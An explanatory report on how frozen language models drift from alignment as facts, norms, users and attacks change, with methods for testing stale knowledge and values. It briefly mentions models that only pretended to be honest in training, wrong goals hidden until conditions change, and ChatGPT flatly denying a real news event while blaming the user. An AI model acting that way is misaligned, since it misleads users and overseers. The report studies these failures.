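# Whether frozen AI models become less aligned as the world changes

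## What a frozen model is and what "less aligned" means

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly calculating what should come next. The calculation uses billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Companies usually stop adjusting the weights before they release a model, and the same weights then produce every answer until the company replaces or withdraws the model. Most language models in public use are frozen, which means their weights do not change while people use them.

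Meanwhile, facts, laws and manners change, and so do the people who use the model and the tricks of those who want to abuse it. Alignment is, roughly, the match between what an AI system does and what it ought to do. That match can get worse even if the model stays the same. This can happen in several ways, which are easy to confuse because people use both "the model" and "aligned" to mean more than one thing.

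### From training to release

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for keeping models current, divides training into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns grammar and general knowledge by predicting the next piece of text across a very large collection of books, websites and papers, but it can still do little besides continue a text. In fine-tuning, it learns to follow instructions from examples paired with good responses. In the alignment stage, developers collect human judgements about which responses are better and adjust the model's weights to make responses like the preferred ones more likely, which substantially reduces harmful and biased answers.

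Then the developer freezes the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the full sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights are frozen, evaluators test the same model that the company releases, and nothing a user types changes those weights. To improve the model, the company trains a new version, tests it and releases it in place of the old one. The paper illustrates the drawback with an imaginary coding assistant whose training ended in January. The assistant has no information about software libraries published in March, and it repeats a mistake in a team's code however often the team corrects it.

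While a model's weights are frozen, a test result still describes how the model answers the test questions. But those questions can become less like what people ask, and the marking scheme can become incorrect. The Initiative is therefore partly right that a test result stays valid until the next update.

A model is already somewhat out of date on its first day. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. *Choosing a model*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives two such dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The training data runs to July 2025, but the model's knowledge is most reliable only up to January 2025. The version's identifier is dated 29 September 2025, so its reliable knowledge was already about eight months old by then.

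The alternative to freezing is continual learning, in which experience during use changes a system's lasting behaviour, through its weights or a stored memory. (The Initiative uses the term only for changes to weights.) *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers mostly avoid continual learning because a network often gets worse at old tasks when it learns new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

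### The weights and the system around them

Users interact with a deployed system, which consists of the model plus its instructions, search tools, memory and filters. Any of these additions can change while the model's weights stay fixed, and they are all that most businesses can change. According to *Enmo Safety* (2026), most teams that deploy a language model cannot retrain it. They pick one from a catalogue, add a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words) and some connecting code, and release the result.

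The wrapping around a model's weights makes a large difference. Anthropic's Fable 5 has safety classifiers, which are separate filters that check requests or answers. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Fable 5 scores much like the related model Mythos 5, except where these classifiers trigger and it scores like an older, weaker model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong review of the next pair, describes the two as the same model with classifiers added to one. Such classifiers are one kind of safeguard, which is anything meant to stop misuse, whether developers train it into the weights or place it around them.

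Instructions can repair a model as well as restrict it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card reports some regressions, or faults that an update introduces into previously good behaviour, in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company addressed them largely by rewriting the system prompt of its chat service, and left changes to the weights for a later release. Changing the system prompt can also do damage. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of the chatbot Grok on the platform X were given a version with an altered system prompt. Grok's maker blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

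Changing how much a frozen model reasons can change how it behaves. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step, its answers looked normal until the harmful share passed three-quarters. With reasoning switched off, the same weights produced increasingly bad behaviour as the share grew. An operator who turns reasoning down to save money may therefore see behaviour that never appeared in the release tests.

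Outsiders can also extend what a frozen model can do. Goemans and colleagues collect examples, including Big Sleep, which combined a Google language model with a code browser and a debugger and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. A model that was too weak to be dangerous on its own may become dangerous once someone builds better tools around it.

The most common way to keep a frozen model current is retrieval, which gives the model up-to-date documents when it is used. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that an operator can delete a retrieved document that turns out to be harmful, but nobody can yet reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

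### Same name, different model

When users complain that a model has got worse, the provider may have changed it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not publicly disclose. The change may be in the weights, in the surrounding system, or at the surface, as when a chat service swaps one model for another mid-conversation.

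Much of the trouble comes from aliases, which are names that point to whichever snapshot (a fixed version of a model) the provider currently favours. The alias deepseek-chat stayed available without interruption while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that all offer versioned names, but only two publish a central list showing which snapshot each alias stands for. None gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering a request is the one described in the safety report.

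The changes can be large. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. Those were openly different versions of one service. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports a more troubling case, comparing two rounds of tests on ChatGPT-5 through the same programming interface. In August 2025 harmful behaviours outnumbered good ones by about ten to one, but in October good behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by a similar ratio. A different group ran the August tests, so differences in method could explain some of the gap, but the older ChatGPT-4o gave roughly the same results both times, which is evidence against this.

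Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes directly. Every hour they sent a single letter to 189 model endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models), requested one token of output (a word or piece of a word), and recorded the probabilities returned with it. A change in the weights or the serving software shifts those probabilities. Over more than four months they flagged 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, and none occurred on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The method does not distinguish new weights from new hardware, so the 37 are changes in the service as a whole, and some may have been harmless.

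A deployer who needs a truly frozen model should therefore ask for a snapshot. Anthropic says in its platform documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier, although some of its older short names are aliases whose target can change. Users have to trust Anthropic on this, whereas the hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that nothing has changed. Someone who keeps a copy of open weights can run the same check on the file.

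### Alignment as distance from a moving target

To say that a model with fixed weights has become less aligned, one needs a target to measure its behaviour against. This alignment target is the behaviour that would be right for a given request at a given time, by a stated standard. The standard might be a law, a company policy or the considered opinion of a population, and the same answer can meet one standard and fail another. A norm change is a shift over time in a population's view of what is acceptable or right, and any standard tied to that view shifts with it.

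The average misalignment of a model at time t is then

L_t = E over requests x drawn from D_t of loss(model(x), target_t(x))

D_t is the mix of requests that reach the model at time t, and E means the average over that mix. The loss is zero for a right answer and larger for worse answers. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, so L_t is the rate of harmful answers. (Models choose words partly at random, so strictly the loss averages over the answers a model might give.) The word "model" has no subscript t because a frozen model does not depend on the date, while the mix of requests and the loss do.

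Take two dates, 0 and 1, and write loss_t(x) for the loss on request x by the standard of date t. Adding and subtracting the old losses under the new mix splits the change in two:

L_1 − L_0 = Σ (D_1(x) − D_0(x)) × loss_0(x) + Σ D_1(x) × (loss_1(x) − loss_0(x))

The first sum is the loss of alignment from a changed mix of requests, judged by the old standard. It is positive when requests that the model handles badly have become more common. It can also be negative, because a frozen model becomes better aligned if usage moves towards easy requests. The second sum is the loss of alignment from changes in the right answers, each weighted by how often the request now comes up.

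Statisticians have long used this split for simpler systems. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) writes the joint probability of inputs X and correct labels y as P_t(X, y) = P_t(X) × P_t(y|X), so drift can come from the inputs, the labels that go with them, or both. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs has to sort cartoons. Only the inputs have changed, since a drawing of a cat should still be labeled a cat. This is a case of distribution shift, which means that the mix of requests or situations a model meets differs from the mix in its training and tests.

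Changes in the right answers are harder for a frozen model to handle. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and correct labels, and that any remedy must include further learning. This is true of arbitrary changes, but right answers rarely all change at once, and a language model, unlike the classifiers in that literature, can read a new rule in its instructions and apply it.

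Attackers are part of D_t, but they need separate treatment because they choose x to make the loss large. Suppose a share a of requests comes from attackers who always use the best method they know, and let K_t be the set of methods known at time t. Their contribution to L_t is a × (the largest loss that any method in K_t achieves). If attackers forget nothing, K_t can only grow, so with the weights, the standard and a all fixed, this term never falls. It rises whenever somebody finds a better method, even though the weakness was in the weights on release day. Better tests also reveal existing weaknesses. *Enmo Safety* cites work on an evaluation that keeps getting harder, in which measured safety keeps falling. A filter outside the model can lower the term by blocking a known method, which is one reason to distinguish the weights from the whole system.

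Standard learning theory offers little assurance that a frozen model will stay aligned, because it assumes one loss and one mix of requests. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes to relax that assumption. It considers a family of requirements, each with its own loss, examples and threshold, and asks how many of them a learner must see before it does well on the rest. With a good answer, developers would know how to train models that stay aligned longer. But any such guarantee depends on assumptions that link the observed requirements to the unobserved ones, and those assumptions may not hold for next year's norms.

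### A worked illustration

These numbers are hypothetical. At release, 90% of requests come from ordinary users, who receive harmful answers 1% of the time. The other 10% come from vulnerable users, perhaps people in a mental health crisis, who receive harmful answers 5% of the time. Later, the share of requests from vulnerable users rises to 30%. Later still, official advice changes on a topic that makes up 2% of requests, spread evenly across both groups. The model keeps giving the old advice, which is now always harmful.

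| Situation | Calculation | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 5% | 1.4% |
| Vulnerable users grow to 30% | 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 5% | 2.2% |
| The right answer also changes for 2% of requests | 0.98 × 2.2% + 0.02 × 100% | 4.2% |

The rate has tripled, although the weights haven't changed. In the second row, the model treats each group exactly as it did at release. A company that reran its original test, with the same 90 to 10 mix and marking scheme, would get 1.4% every time and conclude that nothing had changed.

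The new advice raises the rate by about 2 percentage points, more than the 0.8 points from the tripling of vulnerable users, because the model fails on every affected request. This assumes that the old advice always does harm. If it did harm half the time, the last figure would be about 3.2%. A plain rate also counts a clumsy remark and a fatal one equally, so anyone using the formula seriously would want to weight failures by severity.

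### Out of date, out of step, or wrong from the start

A rise in L_t does not reveal its own cause, and three quite different conditions can produce one.

A model may lose competence because its facts are old. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, on texts from different periods and tested them on eight tasks. Over five years, the score for guessing a politician's party from a tweet could fall by as much as 40 points out of 100, while the score for guessing a reviewer's star rating fell by as little as 1. The sizes of these drops will not carry over to today's models, but they show that performance can decline quickly on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Such declines come from outdated information, not from a fault in the model's aims.

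A model may also stop matching what people want even while its facts remain correct. Chen, Sun and colleagues treat drifting preferences as a separate training problem. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) gives a hypothetical example that is easy to imagine. An assistant learns to obtain consent before it acts, and at the time of training consent means explicit approval. Its users later grow attached to it and approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still follows its rule, but the rule no longer serves its original purpose.

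In the third condition, the model acquired a wrong goal in training, but that goal recommended the same actions as the right one until conditions changed (researchers call this goal misgeneralisation). The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) separates such failures from incompetence and treats harmful goals as the more serious concern. In the formula, the loss on requests that reveal the wrong goal was high from release, but D_t did not yet include them. Once it does, L_t rises exactly as it would under an ordinary change of users, so the average loss cannot be used to distinguish the two. The distinction matters for repair because retrieval can supply a missing fact and a new instruction can convey a new norm, but neither removes a wrong goal.

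A frozen model can also look worse only because newer models are better. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 across the board, but Opus 4.8 had not become worse. The gap may matter to a buyer, but it is not evidence of drift. A lower score on a newer test is not evidence of drift either, because the test may simply be harder. Luu and colleagues avoided both problems by holding the test period fixed and varying the period of the training data. They kept the base model and the amount of data the same, so the difference in score reflected the age of the data.

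### Two opposing claims

Some people think that not updating a model is itself a hazard, while others worry about changing it. Spizzirri defends the first view with a general argument that a statement of values becomes dangerous as soon as it is no longer corrected in response to the world it governs. He grants that fixed values are often adequate for bounded tools under outside supervision. His warning is about autonomous systems that change the conditions they work in.

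*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives a more technical version of the claim. It outlines how a company might argue that an AI research agent is safe to use internally. Training rewards the agent for honest answers, uses a second AI system to expose its errors, and is meant to push the error rate below a set bound. The developers then keep training the agent on its actual work, because new conditions could otherwise raise the error rate again. Freezing the agent would therefore remove part of the argument that it is safe. But Buhl, Pfau and colleagues worry most about a model that only pretended to be honest in training, which is a different problem from a model with outdated manners. Continued training also works only where a few mistakes do little damage. Where a single error could be catastrophic, correcting the model afterwards is too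 late, and they say explicitly that this part of the case breaks down.

The opposing claim is that each update weakens oversight more than staleness does. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues this in terms of certification. Between release and retirement, a model accumulates benchmark reports, attack tests, integration tests and outside approvals. These all refer to one exact set of weights, so after an update they describe a different model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning even on wholly benign material, such as maths tutoring, degrades safety behaviour unpredictably. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that a model can pass every test of its answers and still turn harmful after a single training step, and that such tests cannot distinguish it from a sturdier model. The theorem shows that such fragile models are possible,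 but not how common they are.

Both claims could be partly true. A frozen model may drift away from its target while every attempt to correct it puts something else at risk. The practical dispute is over which loss is larger for a given use and period. The risk of updating also depends on how it is done. A discrete update allows time to test the new version, so its drawbacks are the work of testing and any problems the tests miss. A system that learns continually changes without a pause for testing, and its evaluations start to go out of date as soon as it begins to learn.

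## Checking whether its knowledge has gone stale

A frozen model can fall behind simply because a fact changes after its training. Testing for this takes four steps:

1. Find the date at which the model's knowledge effectively ends, separately for each subject that matters to its users.
2. List facts in those subjects that have changed since then, with the old answer, the new answer and the date of the change.
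3. Ask about each fact with and without a date in the question, and with and without retrieval.
4. Score confident old answers separately from admissions of doubt.

A recent change in German tenancy law makes a good test question. Until the end of 2024, a tenant who objected to a notice of termination had to do so in a letter signed by hand. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. A tester can ask whether a tenant's email is valid, first without a date, then with a date in February 2025, then with the text of the new law attached. The tester should also ask about an email sent in 2024, when the old rule still applied, because a model that applies the new law to every case is also wrong. The example comes from *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), which used a language model to draft 697 questions of this kind and kept the 312 that legal experts accepted.

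### Where the model's knowledge ends

Developers usually publish one cutoff date per model, but a model's knowledge can end at different times for different subjects. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define the effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia or a tax code, as the date of the version that the model's knowledge matches best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and tested which version each model predicted most easily. Some models' effective cutoffs exactly matched the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training data. The RedPajama models best matched versions from 2019, although their training data included a copy from March 2023. New collections of web pages contain a lot of old text, and the software that removes duplicates misses near-copies, so the training data can contain more copies of older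 versions than of the latest one.

This method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to a text, which many services don't provide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) use only the model's answers. They ask 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week, and tell the model to reply "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer. They then use a statistical procedure to look for dates at which the scores drop abruptly. They count refusals separately, because a model may have learned to decline questions about a period that its training data covered.

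| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Detected drops | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | not given | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | not given | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |

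Asking a model for its own cutoff is unreliable, and the developer's date can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on the next 22 months and 0.05 after that, so its knowledge became sparser long before the official date. Pęzik and colleagues suspect that separate phases of training caused this. Another likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so any training set holds less about recent events. Anthropic acknowledges the problem by giving a separate date for reliable knowledge.

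The refusal column matters most to a deployer. When asked about events after their knowledge ended, Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always declined to answer, while GPT-OSS-120B answered about two-thirds of the questions. But news questions are a poor test of a model's knowledge of drug guidelines or building codes, so a deployer in those fields needs its own questions, each tied to a date.

### Finding facts that have changed

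Published benchmarks are a poor source of test questions, because their answer keys go stale too. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took five popular tests of factual knowledge and picked out the questions whose answers can change. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the official answers to those questions were out of date. One test from 2023 still gives China as the world's most populous country, though India has overtaken it. The percentages are approximate because the researchers searched for current answers automatically, and the search was right in about 90% of a checked sample.

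If a test's answer key is out of date, a model can be marked wrong for giving the current answer. This happened to GPT-4o-mini on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the test. A company that compares its frozen model with a replacement on such a test may therefore mistake an improvement for a regression.

*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) takes medical questions on which the accepted verdict has changed and scores each model against both the old verdicts and the latest ones. Because the questions are the same both times, their difficulty cannot explain a gap between the two scores. A model that scores higher against the old verdicts is mostly repeating outdated medicine. Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher against the latest verdicts.

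A test made up entirely of changed facts will produce a much higher failure rate than users experience. To estimate the rate for users, the tester has to multiply the test's failure rate by the share of real requests that concern changed facts. If a model confidently gives outdated answers to half of the test questions, and 3% of real requests concern changed facts, about 1.5% of real requests will get a confident but outdated answer.

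### Telling old answers from doubt and invention

A wrong answer about a changed fact may be out of date, or the model may have made it up. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *The Geometry of Forgetting*. They say a fact has drifted if the right answer now differs from the right answer at the model's training cutoff. They wrote 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners, using records that give the exact dates of each tenure. Llama 2, an older open model, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, which is stale recall because he once held the job. For a Croatian club, it named a man who is not in the club's record, which is invention. Retrieval could help with both, but only stale recall shows that the model's knowledge has aged.

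Models are somewhat less confident on average when their answers are stale, but the difference is too small for a filter to catch those answers reliably. Across six small open models, confidence in 31% of stale answers was higher than in the median correct answer. A filter set to catch the least certain fifth of answers missed 55% of the stale ones. Methods that estimate uncertainty were hardly better than chance at detecting facts that had changed, scoring 0.49 to 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

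Elbadry and colleagues did better with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the numbers a model computes internally. Their probe scored 0.83 to 0.95 on facts it had not seen. They also gave pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed after one model's cutoff but before the other's. The probe score was higher for the older model in at least 97.5% of comparisons.

This is puzzling, because a model's weights cannot record an event that happened after training. The probe presumably detects how settled an answer looked in the training data, or how close the question comes to the limits of what the model learned. In the paper's follow-up experiments, strengthening the signal inside a model made it favour the old office-holder less, which points towards the first explanation. Systems could one day use the method to decide when to search. So far it has worked on four kinds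 of fact in models with at most nine billion weights, and it requires access to a model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

A tester without that access has to rely on what the model writes. Prior and colleagues show why the tester should mark the reasoning as well as the verdict. On 115 questions about German laws amended after the models' cutoffs, ChatGPT-5.1 without search reached the right outcome 40% of the time, but many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, so guessing would have done about as well. None of its answers earned full marks for legal reasoning. The researchers instructed the models to decline when they had too little information. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times.

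Putting a date in a question does not guarantee an answer that was correct on that date. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested this by changing the year in questions about medical guidelines, so that an earlier version of the guideline became the right answer. Accuracy on the earlier versions was 25% to 54% of accuracy on the current ones. A model may have learned the latest rule in its training data without learning when that rule took effect.

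### How quickly knowledge goes stale

The early studies measured how quickly performance declined in small models trained for single tasks. Luu and colleagues found that performance fell much more on some of their eight tasks than on others, and that changes in language were not the only cause. In their collection of politicians' tweets, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. Further training on recent unlabelled text helped much less than training on labelled examples from the right period.

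*Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (Nylund, Gururangan and Smith, 2023) found that performance fell almost linearly as the number of years between the training and test data grew. Results by month were seasonal, with a model fine-tuned on news from one December doing relatively well on news from other Decembers. Tests of a model over time should therefore compare the same month in different years, or a seasonal dip may look like ageing. The linear trend is a poor guide to today's models because each model in the study was fine-tuned on a single year or month of text, whereas a modern chatbot learns from decades of text.

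*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended this testing to large models with FreshBench, a benchmark built from forecasting-site questions, such as what range a president's approval rating would fall into on a given day. It compared each model's accuracy on questions that closed before the model's release with its accuracy on later ones. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 66% to 43% by the summer of 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 63% to 23%. Llama 3.1 405B fell less, from 50% to 41%.

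These drops do not measure how often a model repeats an outdated fact. The answer to a question from before the model's release may be in its training data, but the model has to forecast the answer to a later question, which is harder than remembering. Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger models decline faster, but this may only be because those models had remembered more to begin with. Their more useful finding here is that many models did worse on questions from the last 20 months before release than on questions from several years earlier. This fits the gradual thinning that Pęzik and colleagues found, and suggests that a new model may already be weak on the year before its launch.

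A model's knowledge goes stale faster in some uses than in others. How often a deployer should repeat the test depends on how often the facts in its field change and how much harm an outdated answer would do.

### Retrieval or further training

The ways to fix stale facts are to give the model current documents or to put the new facts into its weights. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) compared the two approaches on events from January 2024 to October 2025, using three models whose training had ended before that period. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B.

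| Method | Facts from before 2024 | One fact from 2024–25 | Facts from several dates | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46 | 11 | 1 | 46 |
| Editing single facts in the weights (ROME) | 11 | 3 | 1 | 45 |
| Light fine-tuning on the new facts | 35 | 71 | 4 | 40 |
| Plain retrieval | 11 | 80 | 40 | 45 |
| Retrieval arranged by date (Chronos) | 50 | 92 | 64 | 51 |

The model gained many new facts from fine-tuning but lost some old ones. Plain retrieval did better on recent events, but it cut GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the past from 61% to 10%. The document store covered only 2024 and 2025, so a question about the richest person in 2014 would have brought back names from the wrong decade, and the model apparently relied on them.

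Liu and colleagues propose a method called Chronos, which sorts the retrieved facts into a timeline and prompts the model to add what it learned in training about the earlier period. Without the second step, GPT-4o's accuracy on past facts dropped from 64% to 6%. Including older documents in the archive might have been a simpler way to avoid much of the damage. All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant documents.

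The German law study had similar results with more recent models. On the amended laws, ordinary web search raised the share of right outcomes only to 47% for ChatGPT-5.1 and 63% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Prior and colleagues then built a database of dated statutes that supplied only the versions in force on the date in the question. With it, both models got at least 83% right. Web search was also weaker on cases from before late 2014, probably because search engines favour current versions of a law. The database had an advantage that real services lack, because software could read the relevant date straight from each test question, while clients often leave the date out.

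Even when its documents contain the new rule, a model can fail to apply it properly. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes to medical recommendations, giving them the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98.0% of its answers but applied it in full in only 77.9%. Replacing an old recommendation outright was hardest for the small model Qwen3-4B, whose answers reflected 94.5% of replacements but fully applied only 41.1%.

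Outdated facts account for only a minority of these failures. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers, and its more common faults included small omissions, missing conditions and the wrong strength of recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct 91.6% of the time. But some omissions are harmful. Two clinicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, a sample enriched with failures, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically incorrect. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence, outdated content fell to 4.3%, but the share of fully applied changes stayed almost the same.

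Retrieved documents may also be out of date. One test in *When Benchmarks Age* supplies a passage with each question. Jiang and colleagues found that models agreed more with the old answers and less with current facts when given these ageing passages than when answering without them. Operators who use retrieval have to keep their documents current, because outdated documents can make a model's answers more out of date than they would be without retrieval.

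### Denying real events

On 3 January 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning Wired asked the free, default versions of several chatbots why it had happened. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that it then blamed the user's supposed confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Claude first said that it had no such information as of its January 2025 cutoff. It then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events correctly, as Wired reported in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*.

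The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024, and Wired described its denial as expected behaviour. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, disagreed in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they*. It points out that a cutoff would make the answers consistently out of date, whereas ChatGPT's answers to the same question varied. The model cannot have been trained on news of the raid between one answer and the next, so the service more likely searched the web for some answers and not others.

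A few days later, the same kind of failure occurred with an older event. Earp (2026), in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, asked ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the prize, and it stuck to a false claim about the award. She had won it the previous October, so the news had been online for months.

Chatbots with search tools can avoid such denials, but they are still not reliable about news. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked AI models about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several repeated the misinformation, even after the charity had published corrections. A search tool helps only if the model uses it to find the correction and then relies on that correction over the false claims.

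### When staleness becomes misalignment

By the formula in the previous section, a model becomes less aligned when its facts go stale, even though its aims stay the same. If it gives an outdated answer and had no sign that anything had changed, its only fault is ignorance.

A stale answer is harder to excuse when the model has reason to doubt it. ChatGPT had no information about January 2026, so it had no grounds for a flat denial. The honest reply was that it could not tell without looking. The model may have been sincerely wrong, and the work of Elbadry and colleagues gives this some support, since stale answers often come with high confidence. But a model that has today's date and its own cutoff can work out that presidents, prices and laws may have changed, even if nothing signals that a particular fact is out of date. Operators can supply both dates in the system prompt, though some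 models might behave differently once they infer the date, which needs a separate test.

A user's word is weak evidence for a surprising event, so an honest model need not believe it. The test set should include false recent events as well as true ones, because a chatbot that agreed with every invented event would be no better than one that denied real ones. In both cases, a good answer without search admits that the model cannot confirm the claim, and a good answer with search follows reliable sources. If the model still denies a true event after reading reliable reports of it, missing knowledge no longer explains the denial.

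Agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, should be judged by whether they take the care their task requires. Suppose an agent handles repeat prescriptions and blocks one because of a drug warning that the regulator has since withdrawn. If the agent could have checked current warnings but didn't, it failed to take enough care, even though it blocked the prescription to protect the patient. If the operator gave it neither the date nor a way to check, the operator is mostly to blame, and the deployed system is unfit for the job whatever the model's values are. The same applies to an agent that files a form under a repealed law. In such cases, the tester should examine the log of actions as well as the final answer, because an agent that never checks will still be right whenever the rule has not changed.

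## Checking whether its values have fallen behind the public's

A frozen model can have its facts right and still answer moral and political questions the way an earlier public would have. Testing for this requires a survey question that pollsters have asked in the same words for years. The tester collects the model's answers and finds which year's results they most resemble. Suitable questions are available from the World Values Survey, which has polled dozens of countries in waves since 1981, and the International Social Survey Programme, which returns to each of its topics about once a decade.

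A tester can ask the model what share of a country's people would choose each answer, which measures how well it predicts public opinion. The tester can also ask for the model's own answers without naming a population, which comes closer to measuring the values it expresses when it gives advice. A model might predict opinion perfectly and still give advice that most people now find old-fashioned. The largest studies measure prediction, so they are only indirect evidence about advice.

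### Measuring the gap between two sets of answers

With either kind of question, the tester should ask for percentages across all the options. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared this method with having GPT-4o-mini answer as a single respondent twenty times. Asking for percentages came closer to the real survey in 77% of 1,680 combinations of question and demographic group. The simulated respondents agreed with one another far more than real people do.

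The usual measure of the gap between two sets of percentages is the normalised Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest amount of movement along the answer scale that would turn one set into the other, as a fraction of the largest movement possible. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when everyone has gone from one end of the scale to the other. For a question with K evenly spaced options,

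W(P, G) = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ |F_P(j) − F_G(j)|, summed over j = 1 to K − 1

where F_P(j) is the share of answers in P at option j or any option before it.

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a question about whether army rule is a good way to govern Bangladesh. A table in the paper shows the distance between the results of its two surveys, in percentages.

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Gap |
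|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8 | 25.9 | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1 | 22.2 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1 | 38.9 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 75.6 points, or 0.756. Dividing by the three steps between the first option and the last gives a distance of 0.25, so the average answer moved a quarter of the way along the scale. Comparing only the most popular answers would have missed this shift, because "very bad" was the most popular in both years. The most popular answer stayed the same in 68% of the cases in which Saha and colleagues found a shift in opinion.

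A tester who repeats the test later needs to use exactly the same wording. When Saha and colleagues rephrased their instructions to the open model Llama-3.3-70B, its predictions moved by 0.06 to 0.07 on average. Public opinion had moved less than that on many of their questions over the whole period surveyed.

### Which year the models match

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared models' answers with people's on 75 opinion questions that appear in all of the last three waves of the World Values Survey (2005 to 2022). They scored each model as 1 minus the average distance between its answers and people's. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each scored higher against the most recent wave than against the earlier two.

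Liu and colleagues think the people who rate answers during training may be the cause. The text used in pre-training spans many decades, but the raters apply the standards of their own time. The growth of social media may also have skewed the text towards recent opinion. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test either. One test would be to compare models before and after the rating stage. If raters are the cause, a model keeps the preferences people had when the developer collected the ratings, however long it stays in service.

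The result covers only countries whose answers the models matched about as well as the worldwide average of human answers did. The researchers used the latest wave to pick countries for their main comparison. If they did the same here, the choice may have favoured that wave.

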